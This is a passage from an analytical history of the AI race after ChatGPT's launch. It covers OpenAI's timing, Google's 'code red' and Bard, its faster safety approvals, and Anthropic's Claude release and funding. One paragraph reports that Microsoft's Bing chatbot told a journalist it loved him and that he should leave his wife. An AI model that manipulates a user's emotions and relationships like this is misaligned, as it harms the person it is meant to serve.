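OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If the company would otherwise have launched its chat assistant with GPT-4, the decision in November brought the launch forward by about three and a half months.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI would have kept to a plan it had only considered, though it had already changed its mind about the chatbot at least once that autumn. The true figure would be higher than 104 days if OpenAI had dropped or postponed the March launch, and lower if impatience or the wish for feedback had led it to launch earlier in the new year.

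It also assumes that ChatGPT did not change the date of GPT-4. According to a December 2023 New York Times article quoted in New Savanna (2023), engineers took computing power from other projects to keep ChatGPT running. This may have slowed work on GPT-4, or ChatGPT's popularity may have persuaded managers to release GPT-4 sooner. If GPT-4 and the assistant had been ready at the end of January, for instance, the November launch would have gained only two months.

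Attributing all 104 days to Anthropic requires the stronger assumption that nothing else would have prompted an early release. If OpenAI's other reasons would have led it to launch in mid-January, the rumour moved the launch by between six and seven weeks, less than half of the total. And if Schulman and Altman would have pushed the chatbot out in November anyway, the rumour did not change the date.

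Even the full 104 days would change only when OpenAI launched, not how fast it could build better models. By the time of the order in mid-November, GPT-3.5 was many months old and GPT-4 had finished training, so the order improved neither of them. The launch did later bring in money and users that could help with their successors.

If Reuters is right, Anthropic sped up OpenAI without releasing anything, which would mean that building an impressive model can add to a race even if its developer never meant to launch first. Keeping Claude private could still have been the better choice, because a public launch in the summer of 2022 would have given OpenAI a stronger and earlier reason to hurry.

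### What the staff expected, and what happened

OpenAI's employees called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and most of them seem to have expected a quiet release. The Verge reported that in a poll on the company's Slack, most guesses for the number of users ran from 10,000 to 50,000, and colleagues told someone who suggested a million that this was wildly optimistic. An employee told Hao and Warzel about a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The two accounts may describe the same event. They differ on the highest guess but agree that expectations were low. Brockman, who hosted drinks for the team the night before the release, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a Times article quoted by New Savanna.

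All these recollections date from after ChatGPT's success, when the story of OpenAI's modest expectations had become company folklore (employees printed "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers). However, the launch itself supports them, because OpenAI had so little computing power ready that users in Japan overwhelmed the servers within hours. In January 2023 Altman told investors that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Schulman had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, but not to become so popular with the general public.

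The figures for its early growth are not equally reliable:

| Figure | Period | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | First five days | Brockman, on Twitter |
| More than 30 million users and about 5 million visits a day | After two months | Two unnamed people with knowledge of the figures, in Roose's column |
| 100 million users | January 2023 | Outside estimate based on web traffic |

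The 100 million figure became the famous one. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributed it to "some estimates", by which ChatGPT was also the fastest-growing internet service ever. By December 2023 the Times was stating as fact that the number had passed 100 million within a few weeks, although its own columnist had reported 30 million. Willison considered the lower figure much more reliable and traced the higher one to SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from data collected by browser extensions.

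Five million visits a day is about 150 million a month, which averages five visits each for 30 million users, or one and a half each for 100 million. Both averages are possible for a novelty that many people tried once, and the two user totals may not count users in the same way. The visit figure also comes from the same unnamed sources as the 30 million, so it can't independently confirm that total. But even 30 million was 300 times the highest guess in the betting pool. Google and other competitors now had to respond to a product whose popularity OpenAI had not foreseen.

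## Google's "code red" and what it changed

Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. On 21 December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that the release had led Google's management to declare a "code red", a company-wide emergency. By the end of 2023 Google had launched a chatbot, merged its two main AI laboratories and released the Gemini family of models. But the company had been building language models for years, and some of this would have happened without OpenAI.

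### What the phrase rests on

Citing a memo and an audio recording they had obtained from inside the company, Grant and Metz reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety (the department that deals with harmful content and misuse) and other departments until a developer conference expected in May. They would help develop and release AI prototypes and products. Some employees had orders to build image generators like OpenAI's DALL-E.

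A memo and a recording from the time are good evidence of the reassignments, although readers have only the reporters' description of both. The evidence for the phrase "code red" is weaker, because Grant and Metz attributed it to "management" without saying who had used it or whether it appeared in the memo.

In late March 2023, Pichai told the podcast Hard Fork, "I did not issue a code red" (transcript in Newton and Roose, 2023, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT*). He thought other people had probably sent emails saying there was one, to get things done, and he confirmed that he was asking teams to move with urgency. The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023) attributed the declaration to someone in management and reported that Pichai swore it wasn't him.

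Many later articles have ignored the denial. When OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) stated in its headline that Pichai had done the same three years earlier. Who used the words matters little for the race, because Pichai confirmed the urgency on the record and the Times had documents about the transfers. It does matter for whether Google's leadership set out the changes in a single order. No such order is public, so each change needs its own evidence.

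### From the alarm to Gemini

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | The Times reports the code red | 21 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard, for selected testers | 68 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, with a waiting list | 111 |
| 20 April 2023 | Google announces the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind | 141 |
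| 10 May 2023 | Google holds its developer conference | 161 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google releases the first Gemini models | 371 |

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had largely stayed out of its daily business since 2019 but came back to help. They met executives several times in December and approved plans to add more chatbot features to the search engine, according to a January 2023 Times story that Tabahriti summarised in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*. Pichai confirmed part of this on Hard Fork, saying that he had called both men and met them a few times, and that Brin had been spending time with the engineers "for a while now".

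The same Times story reported that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features, according to the passage quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *Google Comes Out Swinging in the AI Arms Race*. The Times had seen a slide presentation and spoken to two people who knew the plans. The product count covered all of 2023, although people often connect it with the May conference. At the conference, Google announced dozens of AI features and tools, which Fortune (2023) called impressive but somewhat incremental because many only kept pace with Microsoft and other competitors.

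Counting products also exaggerates how much was new. In *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, published that December, Li pointed out that Google had already described some of its image generators and planned to offer them in the second season of AI Test Kitchen, its app for small public trials. An emergency list could therefore include products that ChatGPT had not prompted.

Pichai introduced Bard in a blog post as an experimental service that ran on LaMDA. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 9% after the announcement (Elias, 2023, *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*). Employees called the presentation "rushed" and "botched".

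At a staff meeting on 2 March, Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, answered that Bard had not launched yet. Pichai explained that Google had decided to give it to outside testers and had used the blog post to present it before news could leak. This is a believable reason for an early announcement. It also means that 21 March, not 6 February, is the right date for measuring how quickly Google got a chatbot to the public.

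### Launch dates

Before ChatGPT, outsiders could try LaMDA only in AI Test Kitchen's narrow demonstrations. Seven months after those demonstrations began, Google was offering the public a general chatbot. Google had given a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a WIRED investigation based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the resulting app, said the company had asked for "quality over speed, but fast".

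If the deadline was the public opening on 21 March, the 100 days began on 11 December, which fits the December reorganisation that Grant and Metz described. Google would hardly have needed such an order if it had already planned to release a chatbot that month.

At a Salesforce conference in the autumn of 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". In a longer quotation published by NDTV, he said that the chatbot still had many issues when ChatGPT came out, that people would not have accepted it from Google, and that releasing it then would have been very risky.

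Taken literally, Pichai's remark implies that ChatGPT came out first but barely changed Google's launch date, since a few months after November 2022 is the spring of 2023, when Bard came out. However, that would mean that reassigning teams and setting a 100-day deadline did little to speed up Bard's release. Pichai was also speaking nearly three years later, and Google had an interest in appearing to have been close behind.

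Google's earlier pace suggests a longer wait without ChatGPT. Google took 15 months to go from the first LaMDA demonstration to the trials in AI Test Kitchen. If the next step had taken as long, it would have released a general chatbot in late 2023, about eight months after Bard. This estimate relies on a single interval, and Google might have sped up anyway as the models improved. ChatGPT probably brought Bard forward by between a few weeks and most of a year, and the 100-day order makes the low end of that range less likely.

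Public tolerance for chatbot errors may partly explain the shift. By March 2023, millions of people had seen ChatGPT make things up and had kept using it, so Google could release a chatbot with the same fault and call it an experiment. Mistakes still hurt Google more than OpenAI, as the fall in Google's share price in February showed.

ChatGPT's release explains less well the exact date on which Google announced Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. Bloomberg Law's *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Reid, a vice president of search, denied under oath a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. In testimony quoted by Verdict, Reid noted that Microsoft's presentation had also contained several errors. She said the technology was new and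 made mistakes, so Google had been hesitant to put it forward.

She is right that the errors don't prove haste, since chatbots with much longer testing also make things up. But her answer doesn't explain the coincidence of the dates. Google may well have chosen the day in February because of Microsoft's event, though the project was already under way in December.

### Safety review

The most serious claim about the code red is that Google weakened its safety checks to move faster. The Times reported that Google had set up a fast-track process, known internally as a "green lane", to approve AI projects more quickly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google also considered releasing early prototypes under lower trust and safety standards, to limited numbers of users and with a warning that the models could produce false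 or offensive statements. Li mentions a possible limit of 500,000 users.

SiliconANGLE and Li both summarised the original Times report, so they do not independently confirm it. They also describe only what Google might do. Lower standards for a small audience are not necessarily new or reckless, because companies nearly always accept faults in a trial that they would not accept in a finished product. AI Test Kitchen had worked in much the same way. But half a million people is a large trial, and some harms, such as convincing false information, can spread beyond the people who signed up.

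Casey Newton, one of Hard Fork's hosts, asked Pichai whether safety checks still applied in the green lane. Pichai replied that bottlenecks arise when many parts of a big company move at once, and that Google was removing them. He called the commitment to privacy, safety and responsible AI "unwavering", and said Google could have released some products earlier but was taking its time.

A product's time in review includes both the hours people spend examining it and the weeks it spends waiting for them. A company can cut the waiting without making the examination less thorough, for instance by moving AI products to the front of the queue or assigning more reviewers to them. It can also cut the examination, or let managers overrule the reviewers' findings. From outside, all of these look like a shorter gap between a finished product and its release. Telling them apart would require knowing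 which tests Google ran before and after December 2022, and how often reviewers stopped a launch.

The transfer of Trust and Safety staff is also hard to interpret. Google may have put safety specialists into product teams, where they could catch problems earlier. It may also have given people who used to judge products a stake in releasing them. As Newton understood it, many employees' bonuses and promotions now depended on meeting an AI-related goal, which would have made it more awkward for anyone to delay a product.

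Google's handling of Bard partly supports its answer. Google tested Bard with selected outsiders for six weeks before opening it to the public. Pichai said the company had deliberately used one of its smaller models because it did not want to release a more capable one before it was sure it could handle it. Elias reported that Google also asked all its employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. This quickly produced a lot of feedback, but most of the testers were not trained to look for dangerous behaviour, and the request came after the announcement.

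Goldman recalls that Gemini drew a backlash for historically inaccurate images and that Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks. Both episodes came after the first Gemini release, when the 100-day rush was long over. They could reflect lasting damage to Google's review process, or the difficulty of predicting what a chatbot will do with millions of users. Google certainly sped up its approvals in response to ChatGPT, but it is less clear how much actual safety work it gave up to do so.

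### Staff and money

The evidence on resources is better, at least about the direction in which they moved. The memo and the recording described people moving to AI work, and Fortune (2023) reported in March that Google had asked its AI teams in February to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Pichai spoke of "harnessing the resources in the company". The founders' time was a smaller resource, though their approval probably made it easier for managers to take people from other projects.

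At first, the staff and computing power for this work came largely from elsewhere in the company. Google announced sweeping job cuts in January 2023, the same month the Times reported the plans for more than 20 products. A project can gain many staff while the company shrinks, so Google's total headcount is a poor measure of its effort on chatbots. The reports don't give figures for how many people or how much computing power moved.

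Google was already spending heavily on AI before ChatGPT. When an employee complained in March that launching AI seemed like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", Pichai answered that no other company spent more on AI research and development. He was defending himself to his staff, but Google's research record makes it plausible that the budget was very large. ChatGPT's main early effect on Google's resources was to shift existing researchers and engineers towards products.

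A shift from research to products can even slow down the next model for a while, if the people who would have built it are fixing a chatbot instead. Finding out whether Google also bought more chips and data centres than it had planned would require looking at the years after 2023.

### Better models

Bard was not an advance in capability. It ran on what Pichai called a lightweight and efficient version of LaMDA, and he compared its release to entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. Google had better models in the laboratory, including PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model presented in April 2022. Pichai promised to move Bard to a version of PaLM within days, so Bard's first upgrade also drew on work that Google had started well before ChatGPT.

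The merger of Google's two AI laboratories was a bigger change. Google Brain was part of Google, while DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, still operated separately, and each had been training large models. Pichai moved DeepMind inside Google and combined it with Brain to form Google DeepMind, according to the introduction to Decoder's *Google’s Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft* (2023). A merged laboratory can devote its best people and computing power to one very large model instead of dividing them between two.

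Seven weeks earlier, at the staff meeting on 2 March, Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had still praised the company for having "two of the best AI research teams in the world". Either the leadership had not yet decided on the merger or Dean was not ready to announce it. ChatGPT is a likely cause of the merger, since the two laboratories had worked side by side for nine years and Google combined them in the fifth month of its response, but no document from the time establishes this. Large companies often merge teams that do similar work, and the growing cost of training would have given Google a reason to do so eventually.

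Gemini was the merged laboratory's first major result. Google said at the May conference, less than three weeks after the merger, that the model was already in training, so preparations must have begun while Brain and DeepMind were still formally separate. The first versions came out in December 2023, and the largest, Ultra, followed in February 2024. Google also renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini that month (Liedtke, 2024).

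Google would certainly have trained a successor to PaLM without ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA in May 2021, PaLM in April 2022 and PaLM 2 at its May 2023 conference. Gemini followed in December 2023. That seven-month gap was shorter than the earlier ones, which is consistent with Google hurrying, but the models were very different and three intervals are too few to establish a trend. At most, the dates support the claim that ChatGPT probably influenced how Google organised and staffed Gemini, and may have brought it forward by some months.

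### What Google would have done anyway

Google had a strong commercial reason not to release a good chatbot. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue in 2021, according to Grant and Metz, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. "Google has a business model issue," said Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran a start-up with similar technology. In *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*, Carpenter (2022) put the revenue from search and Google's other websites at $149 billion for the year. Writing on 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's launch, he thought Alphabet had little to gain from rushing out early projects that could damage trust or reduce that income.

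His column records how the incentives looked before anyone outside Google knew of an emergency, and they had looked much the same inside the company. In 2021, according to Bloomberg's podcast *Googling in the ChatGPT Era*, some employees in Google's search division proposed a chatbot that would answer certain questions directly, alongside the usual links. Google had the idea and the technology at least a year before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but had not released such a product to the public by then.

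Pichai told Hard Fork that Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good OpenAI's researchers were, but was surprised by how much users liked ChatGPT. He said Google had perhaps looked more at the ways such models go wrong, while users saw their potential. Google therefore learned more from ChatGPT about demand than about technology. It would have learned the same from any chatbot that caught on with the public, including Claude.

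Google's motives for waiting later came up in court. The US Justice Department had sued the company in October 2020 for illegally maintaining a monopoly in search. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, recalled that there was little sign then that AI would matter much to the case. At the trial in the autumn of 2023, the government argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held it back to protect its monopoly, citing how fast Google moved once Microsoft had entered the market. Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, testified that it had not yet been "responsible" to release the technology because of problems with accuracy and toxic language. He said Google had kept it "behind the covers" while developing it gradually, as Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*.

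The government and Google each had something to gain from their version. The government needed to show that consumers had been harmed, and a delayed invention would count as harm. Google's executives, who usually praised its AI to investors, had reason to play it down in court. Yet both sides agreed that Google had the technology and chose not to release it, which is the point that matters most for the race.

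The Times reported Google's code red in December 2022, before Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public in January and February 2023. This weakens the government's argument, as reported by Alba and Nylen, that the code red followed as soon as Microsoft's highly publicised deal and Bing plans became public. Microsoft may have added to the pressure, but ChatGPT alone was enough to start the response.

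The court never had to decide why Google had waited. In August 2024 it ruled that Google had broken the law through exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine on browsers and phones, but it declined to make any finding about anticompetitive intent, according to a later opinion (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The trial record is also less informative about Google than it might seem. For example, one of the government's exhibits on Bard was Elias's article for CNBC.

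Raghavan gave his explanation under oath, and it fits what Google's researchers had published about LaMDA, so concern about errors was very likely a real reason, though probably not the only one. When Hard Fork's other host, Kevin Roose, asked Pichai in March 2023 how much of the delay to Bard had been about safety and how much about the product, Pichai said it was "tough to say" and talked about the many things that have to come together in a successful product. Google's pace changed in December because it had more to lose by waiting, not because LaMDA had become much more truthful in the three weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

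The reassignments and the 100-day project have the strongest links to ChatGPT, supported by contemporary documents, Pichai's statements and later interviews with employees. The green lane is also strongly linked, since its purpose was to release AI products sooner. The main evidence linking the merger to ChatGPT is its timing. PaLM, Google's first image generators and its use of language models to interpret search queries all came before ChatGPT, and Google would have kept improving them without it.

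Despite the alarm, Google was slow to change search itself. In April 2023 Meyer (2023), in *Google's search dominance made it complacent*, relayed a Times report that Google was adding AI to its existing search engine and building an entirely new one. Six months later its generative search was still an experiment, available only to people in the United States, India and Japan who turned it on, and it carried a disclaimer about its limits. Raghavan testified that several million Americans had tried it. ChatGPT had pushed Google into releasing a separate chatbot in less than four months, but after almost a year Google had still not given generative search to most of its search users.

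## Claude's release and the investment of 2023

While Google was rushing to build Bard, Anthropic was letting a few companies try Claude. It offered Claude to approved customers in March 2023 and opened it to the general public in July. Investors promised Anthropic more than $6 billion that year, most of it from Amazon and Google. Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so Anthropic probably affected the race more through this money than through its product.

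### From partner tests to a public website

Claude's first business users tried it in a closed alpha, an early trial for invited partners. They included the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), the launch announcement of 14 March, said only that the trial had lasted "the past few months". Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, dated a limited test to January. If the trial began before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Anthropic was already moving towards a product by then, and Amodei's later account that the company waited until someone else had gone first would need some qualification.

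At launch, Anthropic offered two versions, Claude and the cheaper, faster Claude Instant. Customers had to request access to use them through a chat page or build them into their own software, but people could also reach Claude through other companies' products. Quora had added it to its chat app, Poe, alongside GPT-4, according to Search Engine Journal (2023), and Notion's customers could use it in a program they already had for work. Singh sees this as Anthropic's way around ChatGPT's head start, since nobody had to decide which chatbot to adopt.

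OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude, and GPT-4 got far more attention. Neither company is known to have chosen the date because of the other.

Claude 2 followed on 11 July, with a website that anyone in the United States or Britain could use. By then, more than 350,000 people had joined the waiting list, according to The Ticker, a student newspaper. ChatGPT had attracted more than 30 million users in its first two months, by the lower of the two common estimates. Anthropic was doing better with companies, and its *Claude 2* (2023) reported thousands of business customers.

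### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

On 7 February, five weeks before Claude's launch, Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced it with Sam Altman. In an interview with The Verge, quoted by Fortune (2023), Nadella called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search, hoped it would "come out and show that they can dance", and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

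The remark is good evidence that Nadella wanted to force Google to respond, but it doesn't show that he succeeded. Another article in Fortune (2023) described Google as caught off guard by the speed of Microsoft's rollout, but Google had been responding to ChatGPT since December 2022.

The Bing launch also shows how a safety-focused lab can add to a race through a partner. OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 in February and did not release it under its own name until 14 March. That day Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had therefore given selected members of the public access to the model five weeks before OpenAI's release, in a product meant to provoke Google.

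In mid-February Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft quickly limited conversations to five questions each. Longer testing before release might have exposed this behavior, although testers often miss problems that millions of users find.

Bing did not take much of the search market from Google. By the autumn Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Oreskovic's *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance* (2023) reported that he also testified in the government's antitrust case against Google, describing how hard it was to escape Google's power in search. Microsoft stood to gain from a ruling against Google, so he had a reason to play down his own product in court. Still,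 the fear of losing customers can be enough to make a rival hurry.

### Had the gap narrowed?

In its essay of 8 March, Anthropic said it was deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models was now smaller. The reasoning is that a release does little to raise expectations or alarm rivals if people can already use something about as good.

Publicly available AI had advanced since the summer of 2022, when ordinary users had no general chatbot as good as ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In February 2023 Microsoft described Bing as "more powerful" than ChatGPT, according to Business Insider. This was advertising, but GPT-4, the model behind Bing, was indeed stronger.

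It is harder to establish how Claude compared with its rivals, because Anthropic published customers' praise at the launch instead of test scores. One Poe user found Claude "more conversational than ChatGPT", and the head of a legal software company said nothing else had matched its capabilities. Anthropic chose these comments to promote the product. The best available figures came in July, when Anthropic compared Claude 2 with Claude 1.3, a slightly newer version than the one it had launched. Claude 1.3 solved 56% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks. OpenAI reported 48% for GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, and 67% for GPT-4 in its technical report on GPT-4.

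The test suggests that early Claude was somewhat better than ChatGPT and worse than GPT-4, though one test that each company ran on its own models can't settle a ranking. This result fits Anthropic's description of the gap as "smaller" rather than closed. On 8 March Claude may still have had a modest lead over ChatGPT, but after 14 March it probably had none. Anthropic's stated reason is fairly convincing for the launch. It is less convincing for the partner tests, which started when ChatGPT was the only comparable product, though testing with a few chosen companies also revealed much less to rivals.

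Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July, solved 71% of the HumanEval coding problems, slightly above the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March. On grade-school mathematics it scored 88%, against GPT-4's 92%. It could also take in up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, enough for hundreds of pages, when GPT-4's limit was about 32,000. In that respect Anthropic had advanced the public state of the art. It had not ruled this out in its March essay, where it promised only to be thoughtful about such demonstrations.

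Anthropic's prospects for funding and computing power had also changed since the summer of 2022. Its largest investor had gone bankrupt, and Google had agreed to supply the computing power that Tom Brown later said the company lacked when it held Claude back. In February 2023 Amodei linked the Google deal to deployment, saying in a statement quoted by Mollman that Anthropic was "going to deploy our AI systems to a larger set of people". With less money in prospect and more capacity to serve customers, Anthropic would have had good reason to start selling even if the gap had not narrowed.

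### The money, in order

| Date | Investor and recipient | Amount | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | FTX's founder and others, in Anthropic | $580 million | Meant for computing infrastructure |
| Late 2022, reported February 2023 | Google, in Anthropic | $300 million to almost $400 million | About 10% of the company; money to be spent on Google's cloud |
| January 2023 | Microsoft, in OpenAI | A reported $10 billion | Followed $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 |
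| May 2023 | Spark Capital, Google and others, in Anthropic | $450 million | Ordinary funding round |
| September 2023 | Amazon, in Anthropic | Up to $4 billion | Paid in instalments; Amazon also supplied computing and distribution |
| October 2023 | Google, in Anthropic | Up to $2 billion | A ceiling, not an immediate payment |

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before ChatGPT's launch. Its sister company, the hedge fund Alameda Research, had put $500 million into Anthropic, according to Financial Times extracts in *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up Anthropic* (2023). That was about 70% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. FTX's creditors got the shares. Anthropic already had the money, but it could expect nothing more from its biggest backer, just as training was becoming much more expensive.

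Reports disagree on the size of Google's investment in Anthropic. The Financial Times put it at $300 million, while a source familiar with the deal gave almost $400 million in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google invests almost $400 million in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023). The lower figure fits better with the $1.45 billion total that Vox reported in July 2023, since adding $300 million to the first two rounds and the $450 million of May 2023 gives $1.454 billion. However, Vox itself put Google's share at about $400 million. The date of the deal is also unclear. If Google agreed to it before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, ChatGPT's success can't have caused it.

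In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's investor presentation. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), the company wanted up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model called "Claude-Next", which was meant to be ten times more capable than the best models of the time. Training it would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, or about 105 days of work at peak speed for Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer.

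Anthropic told investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Askell and colleagues had been unsure in 2019 whether AI offered a large reward for coming first, but Anthropic was now raising money on the claim that it did. Investors would more naturally have taken "anyone" to include OpenAI, though it might have meant only newcomers, in which case Anthropic could have planned to stay level with OpenAI without overtaking it. Companies exaggerate in such presentations, so the claim is weak evidence of how the AI market works, but it shows what Anthropic thought at the time would persuade people to fund it.

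Amazon's commitment in September was nearly three times the total Anthropic had raised by July, and Google's followed the next month, according to the Reuters timeline in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reports 2023 revenue of $41 million, so Amazon had promised up to about a hundred times Anthropic's sales for the year. Amazon was paying for what Claude might become and for the computing business Anthropic would bring it.

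### How a hit product pays for its rivals

ChatGPT could speed up other AI companies by making it easier for them to raise money, even if none of them changed a launch date. Before its release in November 2022, investors had to guess whether ordinary people wanted language models. Afterwards the demand was obvious, and a lab with a comparable model could point to OpenAI's success to raise money for chips and training runs.

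Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had a further reason to invest. If the most popular models ran only on Microsoft's cloud, customers who wanted them would go there. Amazon, the largest cloud company, had no well-known chatbot in September 2023. Backing Anthropic let it offer customers a leading model without depending on Microsoft or OpenAI. Financial Express notes that Amazon became Anthropic's main training partner as well as a distributor of Claude.

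Google's case is different because it already had two strong AI laboratories. Its cloud division made the investment, and the Financial Times described the deal as part of an effort to catch up with Microsoft. The division was also working with other AI companies, including Cohere. Google evidently wanted customers for its data centres as much as it wanted Claude, and was willing to strengthen a competitor of Bard to get them.

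Such deals cost Google less than they appeared to, because Anthropic had to spend Google's money on Google's computers, so much of it would come back as revenue. Google said it would build large clusters of AI chips that Anthropic planned to use "to train and deploy its cutting-edge AI systems", according to MediaPost's *Google Partners With AI Company Anthropic, Reportedly Makes Financial Investment*. This tied the investment closely to capability, since Anthropic could spend the money on little except running and improving models.

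This arrangement predates ChatGPT. Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI, in 2019, was already a cloud services agreement, as Silicon UK pointed out. Some of the 2023 investment would have happened without a hit chatbot. But the scale changed, with Microsoft's reported commitment in January 2023 more than three times its previous investments in OpenAI combined.

Anthropic's financial ties to Amazon and Google have since grown much larger. Daily Sabah puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more by October 2026 and Google's commitment at up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $220 billion on the two companies' clouds. Both companies also resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Amazon invested its first $8 billion through loans convertible into shares and through non-voting shares,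 according to Fortune (2026). Amazon could therefore invest heavily in a safety-focused lab without gaining much formal say over how fast it moved.

### Objections when Claude launched

Some of the criticism came from people who shared Anthropic's worries. Before the launch, Joseph Miller posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* on a forum for effective altruists. The argument in the discussion was that a release would accelerate an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Miller soon deleted most of the post, saying he didn't like it but felt someone had to raise the issue. One reader replied that Anthropic's staff had surely thought of this already. Another wanted a more detailed version, because many newcomers to AI safety trusted Anthropic by default.

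After Anthropic published its essay, Miller asked what purpose a public release served. He could see only more pressure to race, and thought that if Anthropic was selling Claude to pay for safety research, it should say so. The essay does not quite answer his question. Anthropic explained why it needed large models and why it was now less reluctant to deploy one, but a narrower gap only removes an objection to releasing a model, without giving a reason to release it. The obvious reason seems to be financial, given FTX's bankruptcy and the cost of Claude-Next.

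The software researcher Andy Matuschak made a related complaint in his notes on the essay. He found no discussion of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or of the incentives on its founders, employees and funders, who would all have strong reasons to go faster. On this view, good intentions at the start would not be enough once the company owed investors a return.

Anthropic addressed incentives through its corporate structure rather than in the essay. As a public benefit corporation, it had some legal protection if shareholders sued it for putting other goals ahead of profit. It was also setting up a trust that would eventually choose three of its five directors, and whose members would own no shares with financial value. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told Vox that investors who cared only about returns might have picked the wrong company. These arrangements limit what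 investors can demand, but they do less to relieve the pressure Matuschak had in mind, because a laboratory that needs a billion dollars for its next model has to impress investors whether or not they can vote.

### A race already under way

Claude went on sale in March 2023, too late to determine when rivals launched their products that spring. GPT-4 and the new Bing were already finished, and Google was a week away from opening Bard to the public. If the accounts of the rumour inside OpenAI are right, Claude had more influence on a rival's schedule in November 2022, while it was still secret, than it did on its release.

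Anthropic may also have put pressure on OpenAI later in the year. In November 2023, OpenAI announced a version of GPT-4 that could take in 128,000 tokens, four months after Claude 2 had offered 100,000 to the public. But longer inputs were an obvious improvement that customers wanted, and OpenAI had probably started work on them before July, since four months is a short time to develop the feature from nothing.

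The stronger case that Anthropic itself added to the race rests on the investment it raised. Without Anthropic, Amazon would probably have backed another lab or spent more on its own models, and some of the same chips would have been used for training elsewhere. But few teams could have used them as well. Anthropic's founders included people who had led the work on GPT-3, and by 2023 the company had a model that businesses would pay for in place of OpenAI's. Amazon's billions made Anthropic a third well-funded competitor alongside OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI now had to plan for a rival that would be able to afford models as large as its own.

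## Whether AI progress measurably sped up after ChatGPT

If ChatGPT sped up the whole industry, some measure of AI development should have changed pace after November 2022. Capital spending by the largest technology companies rose sharply, but only from 2024. Models' test scores also began to climb faster in 2024, around the time a new kind of model arrived. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown at roughly the same rate since 2020.

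### Computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. The uncertainty range for this estimate is fourfold to sixfold a year. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010.

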